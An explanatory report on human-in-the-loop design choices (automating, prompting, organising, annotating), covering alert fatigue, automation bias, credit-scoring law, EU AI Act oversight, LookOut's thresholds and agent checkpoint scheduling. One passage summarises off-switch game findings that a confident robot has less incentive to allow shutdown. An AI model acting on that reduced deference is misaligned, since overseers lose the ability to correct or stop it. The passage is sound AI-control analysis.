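# Human in the loop designs for AI systems: automation, prompting and augmenting displays compared

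## The four patterns and what separates them

Human-in-the-loop design gives a person some part in the work of an automated system. The person may approve an action before it happens, correct it afterwards, or take the action themselves with the system's estimate in view. Designers call this a task allocation problem. *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025), a university textbook, frames it as deciding whether the system or the user does each task, and how much is worth automating at all.

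The choice between the four patterns usually comes up after an AI system has produced a judgement, such as the chance that an email is fraudulent or that a borrower will default. This choice is separate from the model, so two products with the same model can treat their users very differently. For example, a filter that gives an incoming email a 90% chance of being fraudulent can delete the email, ask the user about it, move it down the list or label it.

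The machine-learning engineer Geoff Hulten (2018) listed five approaches in the chapter *Modes of Intelligent Interaction* of his textbook *Building Intelligent Systems*: automating, prompting, organising, annotating, and hybrids of these. Organising and annotating both change only what the user sees and leave the act to the user, so they count here as one pattern, augmenting display, making four patterns in total.

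A system automates when it takes the action itself. The filter deletes the email, and the user learns of it during or after the act, if at all. (Engineers often use the word more broadly. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, has a definition that covers any function a device performs independently and a human used to perform. Sorting a list would count. For comparing designs the narrow sense is more useful.)

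A system prompts when it stops the user with a question or warning that calls for a response, such as "This message looks fraudulent. Delete it?" In an approval prompt, the system does not act until the user says yes. When a user reads a warning and goes ahead anyway, this is called an override.

Organising changes the order, grouping or selection of what the user sees. The filter moves the doubtful email to the bottom of the inbox or into a junk folder, where the user decides what to do with it. Annotating adds marks, scores, labels or evidence to something the user is already looking at, such as a banner above the email that reads "You have never had mail from this address before". A hybrid uses different patterns for different cases, or switches to another pattern when one fails.

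### Four questions that tell the patterns apart

The patterns differ in who acts and, less obviously, in what happens if the user does nothing. The second difference often matters more, because users are busy and do nothing most of the time. An inattentive user loses an email that the filter deletes but keeps one that it labels, whether or not the email is fraudulent. With a prompt, the result depends on how the designer framed the question. The filter can leave the email in the inbox and ask "Delete?", or hold it back and ask "Release?". If the user doesn't answer, the email stays in the inbox in the first version and out of it in the second, even though the detector and the interruption are the same.

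The other two questions concern errors. A miss is a harmful case that a person or system lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless case that a person or system stops or flags. The harm from a false alarm varies enormously between the patterns, from a lost job offer under deletion to a slightly insulted sender under labelling. The differences are less obvious for misses. A fraudulent email that the detector misses lands in the inbox under every design, but some designs leave the user better prepared for it than others. Every design that relies on the user also adds a second way for a miss to occur, because the user can see the warning and still click the link.

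| What the filter does | Who acts | If the user does nothing | What a miss costs | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the email (automate) | The filter | The email is gone | A fraud reaches a user with little practice at spotting one | A real email disappears, perhaps for good |
| Asks about it (prompt) | The user, or the filter once the user agrees | The email stays or waits, depending on the default | The fraud arrives with no question, or the user gives the wrong answer | An interruption, and less patience for the next one |
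| Moves it down the list (organise) | The user | The email sits low in the list, possibly unread | The fraud sits near the top among trusted mail | A real email gets a late reply or none |
| Labels it (annotate) | The user | The email stays where it was | The fraud arrives without a label, or the user ignores the label | An honest sender looks suspect |

In a video lesson, Hulten (2019) advised choosing between the patterns based on five factors: the forcefulness of the design (how bold its actions are and how hard they are to undo), how often it interacts with the user, the value of a success, the harm from a mistake, and the quality of the intelligence (how many mistakes it makes). The value and harm depend partly on what users notice, because users give the system little credit for benefits they never notice and cannot repair mistakes they never notice.

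He then considered spam. If the filter is close to perfect, deletion is the best design because users never have to think about spam at all. But when the filter makes a mistake, the user loses an important message without knowing it and can't get it back. A junk folder works with a less accurate filter, though users occasionally have to search it. An even gentler design delivers everything to the inbox and adds a reminder to suspicious messages about not giving out personal information. He therefore recommends less forceful designs for less accurate filters.

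His spam example doesn't include a prompt, but the same factors favour prompting in cases that are rare and where mistakes are serious, since each question takes the user's time. The user must also know something the filter has no access to, such as whether an invoice from this supplier was due; otherwise the user will be guessing.

Hulten also wanted the design to produce data for improving the system, which the gentler patterns do better. Users who answer a prompt show whether they agree with the filter, though hasty answers are unreliable. Users who drag an email out of the junk folder also correct the filter as they do so. If the filter deletes emails without showing them, users can't correct its mistakes.

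### Two kinds of hybrid

Hulten thinks most real systems end up as hybrids that treat the easy parts of a problem differently from the hard parts. His example is a filter that deletes messages it rates as certain spam and only informs the user about the doubtful ones. The pattern here depends on the system's confidence, but it can also depend on the stakes. For example, a filter could move a doubtful newsletter to the junk folder without notifying the user, but interrupt the user with a question about a doubtful request for a bank transfer. Choosing the cut-offs is an expected utility problem, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability.

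A fallback hybrid applies one pattern first and moves to another if the first gets no result. The filter asks the user about an email and moves it to the junk folder if a week passes without an answer. A car that sounds a warning and then brakes if the driver fails to react follows the same sequence within a second or two.

The distinction matters because the two kinds fail in different ways. A design that selects by confidence depends on the accuracy of the confidence figure. When the filter assigns high confidence to a wrong result, the system applies its most forceful treatment without human review. A fallback design depends on time and on interpreting silence correctly. The designer has to assume that users who haven't answered either didn't notice or don't mind, but some will have been busy, for example in a meeting.

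### Older scales of automation

Engineers were debating these choices long before machine learning was used in email. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, drew up a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 it reports nothing.

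Much of the later vocabulary maps onto this scale. Level 5 is an approval prompt, level 6 is a fallback hybrid, and levels 7 and above are automation. The label on the email does not fit naturally anywhere on the scale because it offers no course of action. Critics have also objected that a single scale makes more automation look like less human control, and the email filter supports their objection. A junk folder with a one-click restore button automates more of the work than a label does, but the user still makes the final decision.

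*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this problem by splitting the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An email filter that labels automates only the gathering (it looks up the sender's history) and the analysis (it computes a probability). A filter that asks "Delete?" also selects an action, and one that deletes automates all four stages. Organising is still hard to place in this scheme, because the filter does act, but on the list rather than on the email.

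Parasuraman and colleagues also differ from Hulten in what they weigh first. Automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so they judge a design primarily by its effect on human performance: workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors come second. A filter that makes few errors can therefore still be a bad design if its users lose the ability to handle the errors that remain.

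Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, considers levels 6 to 8 of the ten-level scale the most dangerous. At these levels, people believe they are monitoring the machine when they have disengaged, and after long disuse of their skills they cannot recover when it fails. At level 10, everyone at least knows that no one is monitoring it. This is a lecturer's rule of thumb, and the exact levels deserve less weight than the mechanism.

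### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Any design that sends warnings to a person can produce mostly false alarms when the problem it detects is rare, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose that 1 email in 1,000 is a fraud, and that a detector flags 99% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Out of 100,000 emails, it flags 99 of the 100 frauds and 999 of the 99,900 harmless emails. Only about 9% of the 1,098 flags the user sees are real, which means about ten false alarms for every fraud the detector catches.

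In general, if $p$ is the share of cases that are harmful (the base rate), $s$ the share of harmful cases that the detector flags and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, harmless cases so outnumber harmful ones that even a small $f$ produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 1 email in 5 is junk, the same detector correctly flags 19,800 out of 100,000 emails and wrongly flags 800, so 96% of its flags are correct. This partly explains why a forceful design can be tolerable for ordinary spam but unacceptable for a rare kind of fraud.

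A designer can make the detector stricter. Suppose it now flags only 80% of frauds but wrongly flags just 0.05% of harmless emails. The user sees 130 flags instead of 1,098, and about 62% of them are real frauds, so each warning is far more believable. However, the detector now misses 20 frauds instead of 1. A better detector can reduce both false alarms and misses, but for any given detector, fewer false alarms mean more misses.

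Frequent false alarms lead to approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar prompts. In the original example, a user who dismisses every warning unread is right 91% of the time. That habit is hard to call irrational, but it lets through every fraud the detector caught. Even a user who still recognises half of the flagged frauds lets about 50 of the 100 through, although the detector found 99. The problem grows with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, because an agent can send its user a permission prompt (a request to approve one specific action) at each of many ordinary steps.

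Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a user deletes an email from a colleague because the filter put a red label on it, even though it is in the colleague's usual style and about a meeting they arranged yesterday. The bias also occurs when the machine gives no warning. A user who has come to rely on the labels opens a crude scam email because it has none.

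With warnings, fatigue makes users ignore the machine, while bias makes them obey it. The two are hard to treat together because the standard remedy for fatigue, cutting false alarms, gives users better reason to trust each remaining alarm, and users stop checking alarms they have reason to trust. With approval prompts for an agent's own proposals, fatigue and bias both lead users to approve, because the machine has suggested the action.

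Telling people more about the machine may help. *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* cites interviews with 21 pathologists who used a neural network when diagnosing prostate cancer. To use it effectively, they needed to learn more about its strengths and limitations, and they wanted to know what its makers had designed it to do and what data they had trained it on. Such interviews show what users ask for, but only a test of users' decisions can show whether that knowledge helps them catch more of the machine's errors.

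### When an annotation is really a decision

The definitions above describe what the software does, but how people respond can move a design from one pattern to another without any change to the code. If the user never opens the junk folder and the program empties it every 30 days, moving an email there deletes it within 30 days. If the user approves every prompt, the approval is a formality. If a person always follows a score, it is doubtful that they are still deciding anything.

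The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a case of this last sort in December 2023. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies banks and other clients with credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose which factors it used and how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only sent information to its clients and that they made the actual decisions, which amounted to a claim that it only annotated.

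The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. That article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the processing was plainly automatic. The score also met the requirement of a significant effect, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse almost all loan applications from consumers with insufficient scores. The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

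The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing, or get one from the bank, which generally does not have the information. When the score counts as the decision, scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court left it to the German court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

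Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) pointed out that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. How widely the ruling applies is uncertain. Lawyers at Bristows noted that a score may fall outside the rule if the lender relies heavily on other factors, and hoped regulators would explain what drawing strongly on a score means in practice.

It may be hard to measure whether staff are checking a score or just accepting it. If a bank's staff agree with the score 98% of the time, they may have stopped thinking, or the score may be very good and the staff careful. A more informative measure than the agreement rate is how often staff notice that the score is wrong when the file contains evidence of the error.

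### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

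None of this prescribes a pattern. A provider can automate if someone can watch and intervene, or annotate if the user can make sense of the annotation. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There the user of the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which is an approval prompt with two approvers. (EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.)

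Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do, while the SCHUFA ruling depended on how lenders used the score. A credit system's output could therefore count as an automated decision under the GDPR if loan officers rarely depart from it, even if the system has a clear display and a working override button.

As of December 2026, these oversight duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but lawmakers postponed them in July with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For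 AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the duties will start on 2 August 2028.

The amending regulation did not change the text of Article 14, but it narrowed where the article applies. The European Commission can limit specific requirements of the Act, including those on oversight, where product legislation already gives equivalent protection. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

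## A calendar assistant that chooses between acting, asking and waiting

LookOut was an experimental add-on for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something in response. Depending on the estimate, it drafted an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing. Interface researchers at the time disagreed over whether to build software that acted for users or better tools for users to act with. Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, offered LookOut's hybrid design as a middle way and showed how to calculate the cut-offs between its three responses.

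### How LookOut handled an email

LookOut worked in two phases. First, a text classifier read the email's header, subject and body and computed a probability $p$ that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut kept collecting examples during use by storing an email as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

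If $p$ was high enough, or the user agreed, the second phase searched the text for a date and time. It counted relative dates from the day the sender wrote, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. LookOut then opened the calendar, filled in an appointment and left the user to correct and save it. Even at its most automatic, it only produced a draft, so after a wrong guess the user had to do little more than close a window.

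When the sender clearly wanted a meeting but named no time, LookOut opened the calendar at the day, week or month that best fitted the text and let the user pick a slot, rather than guessing an hour. It used organising as a fallback for automating. Horvitz reasoned that a smaller service done correctly still helps the user make progress and leaves them less to undo.

When $p$ was middling, LookOut asked the user. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't reply, the character waited, then treated the silence as a no, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when $p$ was higher, and longer still if it detected a "hmmm". Users who disliked interruptions could switch to a manual mode, where LookOut acted only when they clicked its icon. They could also have a red check mark appear on the icon whenever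 LookOut would otherwise have stepped in, which is a form of annotation.

An offer can also come too early, while the user is still reading. Horvitz logged how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools themselves. They took longer over longer messages, but the relationship was S-shaped, so extra text added little delay beyond a certain length. LookOut used this relationship to decide how long to wait before making an offer. It could also fit the delay to one person's habits, or use a fixed delay if the user preferred.

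Horvitz did not report how often LookOut's estimates were right or whether its users scheduled any faster, so the case for the design rests on the reasoning behind its thresholds.

### Deriving the two thresholds

The user either has the goal of scheduling or doesn't, and LookOut can act, ask or do nothing, which makes six possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each one a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Write $a_1$ for the utility of acting when the user has the goal and $a_0$ for acting when they don't, with $q_1, q_0$ for asking and $n_1, n_0$ for doing nothing. The expected utilities are

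$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0$$
$$EU(\text{ask}) = p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0$$
$$EU(\text{nothing}) = p\,n_1 + (1-p)\,n_0$$

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against $p$. The best option at any $p$ is whichever line is highest there, so the best option changes only where two lines cross. Setting the second expression equal to the third, and then to the first, gives the two thresholds:

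$$p_{\text{ask}} = \frac{n_0 - q_0}{(n_0 - q_0) + (q_1 - n_1)} \qquad p_{\text{act}} = \frac{q_0 - a_0}{(q_0 - a_0) + (a_1 - q_1)}$$

In both fractions, the numerator is the loss from choosing the bolder option when the user doesn't want help, and the other term in the denominator is the gain from choosing it when they do. LookOut does nothing below $p_{\text{ask}}$, asks between the two thresholds, and acts above $p_{\text{act}}$.

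Here is an example with invented utilities:

| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Doing nothing still has a utility of 0.3 when the user wants to schedule, because they can click the icon or open the calendar themselves. Asking is slightly below the best option in both columns, since the user has to answer. The expected utilities are $p$ for acting, $0.7 + 0.1p$ for asking and $0.9 - 0.6p$ for doing nothing. Asking becomes better than doing nothing when $p$ exceeds $0.2/0.7$, or about 0.29, and acting becomes better than asking when $p$ exceeds $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78.

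Without the option to ask, LookOut would act whenever $p$ exceeded $0.9/1.6$, or about 0.56. At that threshold, acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.56, while asking is worth 0.76. Asking helps most near this threshold and adds nothing when the system is nearly sure either way.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window bothers a user more when they are deep in other work, which lowers $a_0$ and raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if no help comes, which lowers $n_1$. If $n_1$ falls from 0.3 to 0, LookOut should start asking at 0.20 instead of 0.29.

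In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI agents that offer help unasked, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend the same geometry to any number of options. An option is never chosen if its line is nowhere the highest. They also warn against using the probability of need alone, because two offers with the same $p$ can deserve different treatment if one has worse content or would lead to a riskier action. A system that stays silent now can still step in later, so the value of silence should include that chance.

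### If the user approves too easily

The 0.7 for asking an uninterested user applies only if they say no. Some will say yes out of habit or haste, and then the system takes an action they didn't want. The following extension is this report's own, not Horvitz's.

Suppose the user catches only a share $c$ of unwanted actions and approves the rest, each of which is then worth 0, the same as acting without asking. The value of asking when the goal is absent falls from 0.7 to $0.7c$, so

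$$EU(\text{ask}) = 0.8p + 0.7c\,(1-p)$$

With $c = 0.8$, asking is best for $p$ between about 0.40 and 0.74. With $c = 0.5$, the range shrinks to between 0.52 and 0.64. Asking compares best with the alternatives at $p = 0.5625$, where acting and doing nothing tie. Asking is worth $0.45 + 0.306c$ there, which exceeds 0.5625 only if $c$ is above about 0.37. For a less attentive user, asking is never the best option at any level of confidence, so the system should act if $p$ is above 0.56 and otherwise do nothing.

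The catch share, which researchers have measured for users of coding agents, is also unlikely to stay fixed. If a designer makes the assistant ask over a wider range, approval fatigue may lower $c$ and so narrow the range in which asking is worthwhile. A threshold calculated for a new user could be wrong for the same user a month later.

A similar result appears in the theory of AI control. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human decide. If the action's true value to the human is $U$ and the human always decides correctly, deferring yields the larger of $U$ and 0, which is never worse than acting. The robot therefore gains from human oversight as long as it is uncertain about what the human wants and the human is fairly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less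 incentive to let itself be switched off when it is very sure what the human wants and knows the human makes mistakes. That robot might still be wrong, which is a reason not to leave the choice between acting and asking entirely to its own estimate.

### When one task has many steps

LookOut made one decision per email, but an agent that books a trip makes dozens, and a wrong date at step 3 can spoil every later step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied when such an agent should stop and ask the user to confirm its work so far.

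In an initial study, eight people supervised three commercial agents on five tasks, including booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most agents ran to the end before the user checked anything, and seven of the eight participants disliked this. One agent let users take over at any moment, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to look.

Participants followed a cycle. They checked whether the final screen looked right. If it didn't, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, then told the agent what to do instead. The agent then redid everything from that step onwards. Participants corrected the agent in 33 of the 40 trials.

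The model built on this cycle minimises the user's expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and the next check comes after step $j$. Let $p_k$ be the chance that the agent gets step $k$ right, given that it has made no error so far. The chance that the whole stretch is correct, and the chance that the first error falls at step $m$, are

$$P_{ij} = \prod_{k=i+1}^{j} p_k \qquad F_{im} = (1-p_m)\prod_{k=i+1}^{m-1} p_k$$

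If $T^*[j]$ is the least expected time needed to finish from a verified step $j$, then checking next at $j$ takes an expected time of

$$T[i,j] = t^{\,j}_{\text{confirm}} + P_{ij}\,T^*[j] + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} t^{\,k}_{\text{diagnose}} + t^{\,m}_{\text{correct}} + \sum_{k=m}^{j} t^{\,k}_{\text{redo}} + T^*[m-1]\right)$$

Confirming always takes the user time. If the stretch is correct, they carry on from $j$. Otherwise, they read every step up to the error, explain the correction, wait while the agent redoes the rest of the stretch, and resume from the last good step.

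For example, if the agent gets 91% of steps right and the user checks after step 4, all four steps are correct 69% of the time. There is a 7.5% chance that the first error is at step 3, in which case the user reads three steps and the agent redoes two. Zhou and colleagues' program starts at the end of the task and works backwards, finding the best place for the next check from each step. Correction time doesn't affect where the checks should go, because someone has to correct every error wherever they are.

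The model assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong and that a check always reveals an error. The study's observations cast doubt on both assumptions. Participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials, sometimes because it was debatable, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Missing an error during a check is worse here than in the LookOut example, because the model then treats all the work before the check as correct.

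### The experiment with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants, recruited from a university community, supervised a simulated agent whose speed and errors the researchers had fixed in advance. It filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and cooked in the video game *Overcooked* in 16. Each participant supervised each kind of task twice, once with each schedule, with the error at the same point both times. A seventh trial contained no error, so participants couldn't assume there would always be one.

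With intermediate checks, participants finished in 229 seconds on average instead of 265, which is 13.54% less time. Times fell by 17% for shopping, 16% for cooking and 7% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to consider recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred the single check.

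Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early. They saved only about 2% when it came in the middle, and they made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

The average saving probably overstates what users would get from an agent with the same error rates. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but the success rates the researchers used in the model (87.5% to 93% per step) imply that about a third of runs would have none. In those runs, the extra checks would only add time. The participants also had nothing to do but watch the agent for fifteen minutes, so their attention had little chance to fade.

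The experiment's only alternative was a check at the end, so it could not separate the effect of having more checks from the effect of placing them well. A simulation in the same paper placed checks at random, at many different average frequencies, and the best of these random schedules came close to the calculated one. Getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than their exact positions, which helps designers who have only rough estimates of where their agent fails.

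### Spacing the checks as agents improve

Zhou and colleagues also simulated a 16-step image-editing task, varying the agent's accuracy. When accuracy is 70% per step or lower, the best schedule checks nearly every step. The number of checks falls quickly once accuracy passes 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. If the agent is weak at one part of a task, the checks cluster there. Checks are further apart when confirmation takes longer, and closer together when diagnosis or redoing takes longer.

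A rough formula shows why. It isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's costs when errors are rare. If the agent errs on a share $e$ of steps and the user checks every $n$ steps, confirmation costs $t_{\text{confirm}}/n$ per step. An error costs the user about half a stretch of diagnosis and half a stretch of redoing, or $e\,n\,(t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{redo}})/2$ per step. The sum is smallest at

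$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,t_{\text{confirm}}}{e\,(t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{redo}})}}$$

An agent that makes mistakes one hundredth as often therefore needs to be checked one tenth as often. The table applies the formula to a 250-step task, using the times from the image-editing simulation (10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to diagnose a step and 10 seconds to redo one).

| Steps the agent gets right | Chance of 250 steps without an error | Best gap between checks | Checks in 250 steps |
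|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | Almost none | About 4 steps | About 60 |
| 99% | 8% | About 12 steps | About 20 |
| 99.4% | 22% | About 16 steps | About 16 |
| 99.9% | 78% | About 39 steps | About 6 |

The success rates that Zhou and colleagues cited, around 30% on multi-step benchmarks, come from the era of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 and are now out of date. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was completing 83.5% of the tasks in a checked version of OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Those tasks take about 30 steps, so if any error made the whole task fail and errors were independent, the agent would get about 99.4% of steps right. At that accuracy, one check halfway through and one at the end would be enough.

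But people also give better agents longer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* introduced a harder benchmark, whose tasks take a skilled person about 1.6 hours and an agent more than 250 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of them, close to the 22% in the table. The match is partly luck, since the new tasks also differ in kind, but it shows how a small error rate adds up over many steps. Agents have improved since. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 72.6% on the part of the benchmark that needs no internet access. That score includes credit for partly finished tasks. Scored the same way, Claude Opus 4.8 got 54.8% on the full benchmark.

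Final results can also hide problems at intermediate steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded agents on their progress through more than 2,800 intermediate goals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. Designers who estimate step accuracy from completed tasks alone may therefore place checks too far apart. The case for checking is even stronger for open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

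### Asking without stopping the work

In both Horvitz's model and Zhou and colleagues' model, the agent pauses when it asks a question. An agent can also keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, as GPT-6 Astra does in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but it waits when the decision is consequential. For small matters, this reverses LookOut's default, because the agent goes ahead if the user is silent. The result therefore depends on which decisions the model treats as consequential. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents often guessed when they should have asked the user.

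Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else is waiting for the same person. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that share one supervisor. Each agent can search its records for a missing detail, ask for it, or do other work. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it is busy. They proved that no rule that treats each agent separately can be optimal, because one agent's question delays another's.

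Their own method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct, which is least likely to hold for a supervisor answering questions from several agents at once.

### Where the numbers come from, and whose they are

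Thresholds lead to good decisions only if the probabilities and utilities behind them are accurate. LookOut's probabilities may have been skewed because half of its training messages were about scheduling. If only one in ten emails in a real inbox concerns scheduling, and nothing corrects for the difference, an estimate of 0.80 should be about 0.31. With the utilities in the example, LookOut would then act when it should only ask. LookOut could reduce the error by retraining on the user's own mail.

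The utilities are harder to correct. Users could replace LookOut's default values or set the two thresholds directly. Setting the thresholds involves the same judgement, although it sounds easier. Someone who tells the system to act without asking at 90% is accepting one unwanted action for every nine wanted ones. That implies an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as skipping the question does good, though few people would describe their choice that way when moving a slider.

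Zhou and colleagues measured their model's inputs in seconds instead of guessing them. Others can therefore check the inputs, but the model weighs every error only by the time needed to repair it. In the model, a permanently deleted file and a wrongly cropped photo differ only in how long the agent takes to redo the step, although nobody can undo the deletion. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They list financial loss, emails to the wrong recipient and privacy breaches among the harms they left out, and they suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions as future work. Their participants also wanted more checks on important tasks such as trip planning, whereas the model sets the frequency of checks by error rates and time.

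All of these utilities measure an action's value to the user, as Horvitz defined it. Tang and colleagues' formula also weighs mostly benefits and harms to the user, in time, interruption, mistakes and privacy. Leaving other people out matters little when the worst outcome is an unwanted window on the user's own screen. But if LookOut sent the invitations itself, an unwanted meeting would waste the time of everyone invited. If counting their time lowers the utility of an unwanted action from 0 to −5, the threshold for acting without asking rises from 0.78 to 0.97. A designer who ignored the guests would make the system send invitations far too readily, and the user might never notice, because the guests would lose the time.

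Recalculating the threshold doesn't help if the user wants the harmful action, because asking protects people only from actions that the user would object to. For example, a user might ask to move a shared meeting to a time when a colleague can't come. The system's estimate of what the user wants would be right, and if it asked for confirmation, the user would say yes.

For this reason some designers put limits on actions outside the utility calculation. In Tang and colleagues' framework, an agent may ask the user to authorise an action but may not take it without authorisation, however much benefit it expects. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that a written policy tied to specific tools determine which actions count as high-impact, rather than the model's reading of the request, and that approval requests name the exact action and its key details. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic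 AI* (2026) would require approval for anything irreversible and closer scrutiny of actions that affect other people.

These recommendations are untested, and most of them still end with a question to the user, who cannot consent on a colleague's behalf. Tang and colleagues also include a cap on the probability of severe loss, which applies even to authorised actions. This cap could do more for outsiders, but it would protect the colleague only if the designer counts losses to people other than the user.

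## Cars that warn the driver and cars that brake

LookOut could wait several seconds for an answer, and little went wrong if none came, but a driver about to hit the car in front doesn't have that long. Front crash prevention systems detect these collisions a few seconds ahead. Some only warn the driver (prompting), while others also brake (automation). Carmakers sold both versions for years, sometimes as options on the same model, so researchers can use real crashes to compare how the two designs handle the same danger.

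### From warning to braking

A camera, a radar or both measure the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is closing. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision. When this time gets short enough, the car warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes.

Cicchino (2018), in *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking*, describes one such system. A green light shows that the car has detected a vehicle ahead, and it turns amber if the driver follows too closely. If a crash is imminent, a red light flashes on the windscreen in most models, and the car either beeps eight times or pulses the seat five times. Versions with radar then brake if the driver hasn't reacted. The system is a fallback hybrid that annotates, then prompts, then automates. A 2021 US law also calls for a warning first and braking second,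 according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

A warning has to come earlier than automatic braking because the driver needs time to react. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers another 30 metres first, so the warning has to come at least 55 metres away, or 2.75 seconds before impact at that speed. Automatic braking can start as late as 25 metres away, or 1.25 seconds before impact.

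At 55 metres, many drivers have already seen the stationary car and are about to brake or change lanes, so the warning is often unnecessary. At 25 metres, far fewer drivers still have a plan that will avoid a crash, so the car has better evidence of a coming crash when it brakes than when it warns. But if the driver takes one second longer to react to the warning, only 5 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the stationary one at about 40 mph.

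### What the crash records show

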